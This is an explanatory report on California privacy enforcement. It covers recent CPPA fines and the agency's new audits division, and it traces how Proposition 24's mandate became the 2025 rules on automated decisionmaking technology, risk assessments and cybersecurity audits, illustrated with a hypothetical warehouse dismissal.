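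A week later the board announced two more decisions, described in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Hertz must test its opt-out systems every quarter and keep an inventory of its tracking technologies. The clothing retailer Filson paid only $217,987 because it showed it could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine, but it must stop passing data from visitors' devices to advertising companies until it can certify that it complies with the board's order.

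The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board decisions* page also lists many cases against data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they don't deal with directly. The agency had brought 17 such cases by November 2026. Most of the listed broker cases are based on the Delete Act, a separate law that requires brokers to register.

The three November fines, together with earlier fines of $1.35 million for Tractor Supply and $1.10 million for PlayOn Sports, total about $7.2 million. The General Motors case, which the agency brought with the attorney general, produced more than all five fines combined. At least seven companies received CCPA decisions between September 2025 and November 2026, a small number for a state of about 40 million people. This supports EFF's 2020 warning that no agency could pursue every violation. The agency can influence more businesses by publicising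 its orders, which show what it expects, and by auditing companies before anyone proves a violation.

The agency was slow to start auditing. Proposition 24 required it to appoint a Chief Privacy Auditor, but according to the National Law Review, the agency did not make this a priority at first. Skadden's *CalPrivacy's New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026) dates the audits division's formal launch to February 2026. Sabrina Ross, the division's head, described its powers to the board in *Audits Update* (2026). The agency can audit a business to investigate a possible violation, because the business's use of data poses a significant risk, or because the business has broken privacy laws before. The agency does not have to announce an audit in advance, and it can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant if a business refuses to cooperate.

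The first audit of a whole sector began on 21 July 2026 and covers gig platforms, the apps that assign rides, deliveries and other tasks to independent contractors. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) said it was responding in part to hundreds of complaints. The auditors are checking whether platforms give workers and customers complete copies of their data within the 45 days the law allows. That data may be the only way for a driver to find out why an algorithm suspended their account. The division plans to publish its findings and to begin audits of automated decisionmaking in 2027.

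## The mandate to regulate automated decisions and the rules it produced

Section 21 of Proposition 24 listed the regulations the measure required, and one sentence in that list became the basis for California's rules on software that decides who gets a job, a loan or a home. The agency took almost four years from its first call for comments to adopt those rules, and its board members disagreed about how much the sentence allowed the agency to regulate.

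### What the sentence requires

Voters enacted the mandate in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* as section 1798.185(a)(16) of the Civil Code, which the Legislature has since renumbered as (a)(15). As passed, it calls for regulations on "access and opt-out rights" over businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling." A business that answers an access request must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for the person.

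The measure does not define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). It also does not specify which decisions matter, whether software still counts when a person makes the final choice, or when a business may refuse an opt-out. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as work performance, health or reliability, but lets the regulator refine the definition. Access and opt-out rights for ADMT appear only in the instruction to write regulations, so Californians would have neither right until the agency wrote the rules.

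Much of the wording comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and defines profiling almost identically. But the GDPR's main protection, in Article 22, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The California sentence contains neither limit. The GDPR also lists exceptions, such as explicit consent, and guarantees human review in most of those cases, whereas Proposition 24 left both exceptions and human review to the agency.

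Mactaggart's first draft of the initiative, in September 2019, would have required companies to tell people when they were the subject of automated profiling and explain the logic behind it, according to HR Policy Association's *AI in HR Under the Microscope in California*. A version dated 2 October had no instruction to write regulations on automated decisions. That instruction appears in Mactaggart's amendments of 4 November, which became the final text of *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*.

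The mandate probably first appeared in the version Mactaggart filed on 9 October. JD Supra's *CCPA 2.0* lists it in a revised draft that would have raised the law's size threshold to 200,000 consumers or households, twice the final measure's figure. The change removed a duty that the initiative would have placed directly on businesses and left a regulator to decide the rules.

### Risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

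Proposition 24 also directed the agency to set requirements for businesses whose use of personal information presents a "significant risk" to privacy or security. The agency had to require these businesses to carry out a thorough and independent cybersecurity audit every year and to regularly submit a risk assessment. The assessment weighs the benefits of processing the data against the risks to the people it describes, with the goal of "restricting or prohibiting" processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits.

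The agency's November 2024 draft turned that goal into a ban on such processing, but the final rule only restates the goal. The agency also dropped a requirement to identify how each safeguard addresses the harms in the assessment, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

A business must still assess the risks of selling or sharing personal information, of most processing of sensitive information, and of using ADMT for a significant decision. It has until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. Although the measure provides for submitting risk assessments to the agency, the rules require a business to file only an attestation and a summary by 1 April 2028, with details such as the number of assessments and the categories of information involved. The agency can demand the full assessment, which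 it would need to judge how well the business weighed the risks.

The audits apply to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, and to larger businesses that handle the data of many people. CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) lists deadlines based on revenue. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue must certify their first audit by 1 April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by 1 April 2029, and the rest by 1 April 2030.

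A company may use its own employees as auditors. To protect their independence, the rules require an executive to certify under penalty of perjury that the company did not try to influence their conclusions. The agency originally wanted a board member to sign.

### From the first drafts to the final vote

The agency's 2021 call for comments covered automated decisions, risk assessments and audits. Its first regulations came out months after the 2022 deadline and left out all three. By then the agency had invited a second round of comments on these topics, open from 10 February to 27 March 2023, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

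The CPPA released drafts of its audit and risk assessment rules in August 2023 and its first draft on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in November. The ADMT draft covered any system that used computation to make a decision or "facilitate" a human's decision. The agency presented it as a basis for discussion before formal rulemaking began.

Mactaggart, by then a board member, became the main internal critic of the ADMT rules. In March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to move the drafts forward, with him in the minority. The staff held three public sessions that May and revised the text. On 8 November 2024 the board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking, and Mactaggart cast the only vote against.

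The draft published on 22 November still covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, meaning that its output was a key factor. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) counted a spreadsheet as ADMT if a business used it to run a regression on its best managers to find their common characteristics, then promoted the junior employees who shared them. It did not count a spreadsheet in which a manager entered colleagues' evaluation scores, calculated a total for each employee and used the totals in deciding whom to promote, because the manager still made the decision.

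The draft also covered practices other than automated decisions. It would have let people opt out of some profiling at work, at school and in public places, and of the use of their data to train certain systems. They could also have opted out of profiling for advertising, including advertising based only on what they did on a company's own site.

The agency estimated that the whole package, including audits and risk assessments, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. It held two hearings and received hundreds of comments. It extended the comment period to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. In April Newsom wrote to the agency, warning that the rules could have unintended consequences and impose substantial costs, and urged it to stay within its mandate.

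The agency published a much narrower text on 9 May. It removed "substantially facilitate," the opt-outs from advertising and other profiling, and every reference to artificial intelligence. For the ADMT rules alone, staff lowered the estimated first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million, CalMatters reported. They expected about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered to fall outside the rules, which accounted for most of the saving.

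The agency made no further substantive changes after another comment period ended on 2 June. The board adopted the package unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025). Mactaggart voted for it and encouraged his colleagues to finish. "We can always come back and reevaluate it," he said, as quoted in IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. The Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

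### The dispute over authority

Mactaggart had sponsored the sentence, but he thought the early drafts went far beyond it. He argued that the definition of ADMT would cover almost any business that used software to help make decisions, and that the agency was inviting lawsuits. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, objected that the draft conflicted with rights and exemptions already in the statute. It also accused the agency of taking over artificial intelligence policy, which the chamber considered a matter for the Legislature and the governor.

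These critics had some support in the text. "Automated decisionmaking" most naturally describes a decision made by a machine, and the sentence never mentions artificial intelligence. The agency writes rules to further the purposes of a privacy law, and section 3 of the measure directs it to consider the effect on business. Their best argument concerned advertising. Proposition 24's advertising opt-out covers only tracking across different companies, and the draft would have used a general sentence about automated decisions to remove that limit, which the measure's drafters had set with some care.

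Labour and privacy groups, including EPIC, thought the final regulations conceded too much. The statutory mandate covers ADMT "including profiling," and profiling requires only that software evaluate someone, which a score can do whether or not a person later acts on it. The drafters borrowed from the GDPR but left out "solely," an omission that is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies only when no human is meaningfully involved. Section 3 also lists the privacy interests of employees and contractors among the measure's purposes, and employees are among the people software scores most closely.

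The groups were probably right that the agency could have kept a broader definition of ADMT. The statute does not define the term, which gives the agency a lot of discretion, and the statute's reference to profiling supports a broad reading. But that discretion also makes the narrow definition defensible, because the agency had to set a boundary. The advertising rule was the most vulnerable to a lawsuit, although the agency could have answered that the statute's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's interests.

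In its replies to comments, CPPA explained that it had removed the references to artificial intelligence at its own discretion, to simplify implementation "at this time." It did not concede that it lacked the power to regulate AI. One commenter feared that companies would now describe their algorithms as AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed, since its definition covers any technology that replaces human decisionmaking, whatever a company calls it. The board could widen the rules again through a new rulemaking without going back to the voters.

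### What the final rules require

The final rules apply the term ADMT to computing that uses personal information either to replace human decisionmaking or to "substantially replace" it. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test for that involvement, which has three parts. The reviewer must:

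- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A manager who approves whatever the software recommends does not meet the test, and neither does one who studies each case but has no power to overrule the result.

The definition includes profiling but excludes tools such as web hosting and data storage. It also normally excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but National Law Review points out that they count as ADMT if they replace human decisionmaking. The regression spreadsheet from the 2024 draft would therefore probably still qualify, although the agency deleted the example.

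The duties apply only to "significant decisions," which provide or deny someone financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Decisions about work include hiring, pay, promotion, the assignment of tasks and dismissal. The 2024 draft had also listed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries. The rules expressly exclude advertising.

Before using ADMT for a significant decision, a business must tell people its specific purpose, how the technology works, what rights they have, and how the business will make the decision for anyone who opts out. A purpose such as "to improve our services" would be too vague. The sentence in Proposition 24 does not mention advance notice, but an opt-out is of little use to people who learn about the software only after being rejected.

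If a person opts out before the processing starts, the business must make the decision without automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). If the processing has already started, the business has 15 business days to stop. After a decision, the person can ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the result. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets.

The opt-out has three exceptions. The broadest applies when a business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The second covers hiring and admissions, if the business uses the technology only to assess how well someone can do the work or the course. The third covers assigning work and setting pay, if the business uses the technology only for those purposes. For the second and third, the business must also make sure that the technology works for its purpose and does not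 unlawfully discriminate. A business that relies on any of the exceptions must still give notice and answer access requests.

### An employee dismissed on a software score

Suppose a warehouse company scores its packers every week on speed, errors and absences. Anyone who stays below 40 points for three weeks loses their job, and a manager's only role is to send the letter. Employees have had full rights under the CCPA since the exemption for employee data ended in 2023, so the company must follow the ADMT rules from 1 January 2027.

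The company must tell the packers about the system in advance. It must also let them opt out or offer an appeal, because the exceptions for hiring and for assigning work do not cover dismissal. Most employers would probably choose the appeal, since an opt-out would require a second way of evaluating staff. A dismissed packer would then get a human review only after losing her job. But she could also ask how the system reached her score. If she found that it had counted approved sick leave as absence, she could use that in her appeal and ask the company to correct the record.

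Suppose the company instead sends the same score to a supervisor who understands how the system calculates it. He reads it alongside the shift records, sees that a broken conveyor slowed her team for a week, and has the authority to keep her on. If he dismisses her anyway, the company has not used ADMT, so it owes her no advance notice, opt-out, appeal, or explanation of the score's logic. She can still request her personal information from the company and correct mistakes in it. The company may also have to do a risk assessment, because a separate rule covers some automated evaluation of employees based on systematic observation.

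The difficult cases fall between these two. A supervisor who approves 60 dismissals in a morning without opening a file has not analysed anything, so the company is still using ADMT. But if the company believes it is not, it will not send a notice, and the packer will have little reason to suspect a violation. She also cannot sue over a violation, so she would depend on the agency or the attorney general to find out how the supervisor worked. That makes the audits of automated decisionmaking that the agency plans for 2027 especially important.

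Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions covers technology that materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing, even when a person makes the final choice. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. The packer whose supervisor studied her score would probably be covered in Colorado, though she would have none of the new ADMT rights in California.
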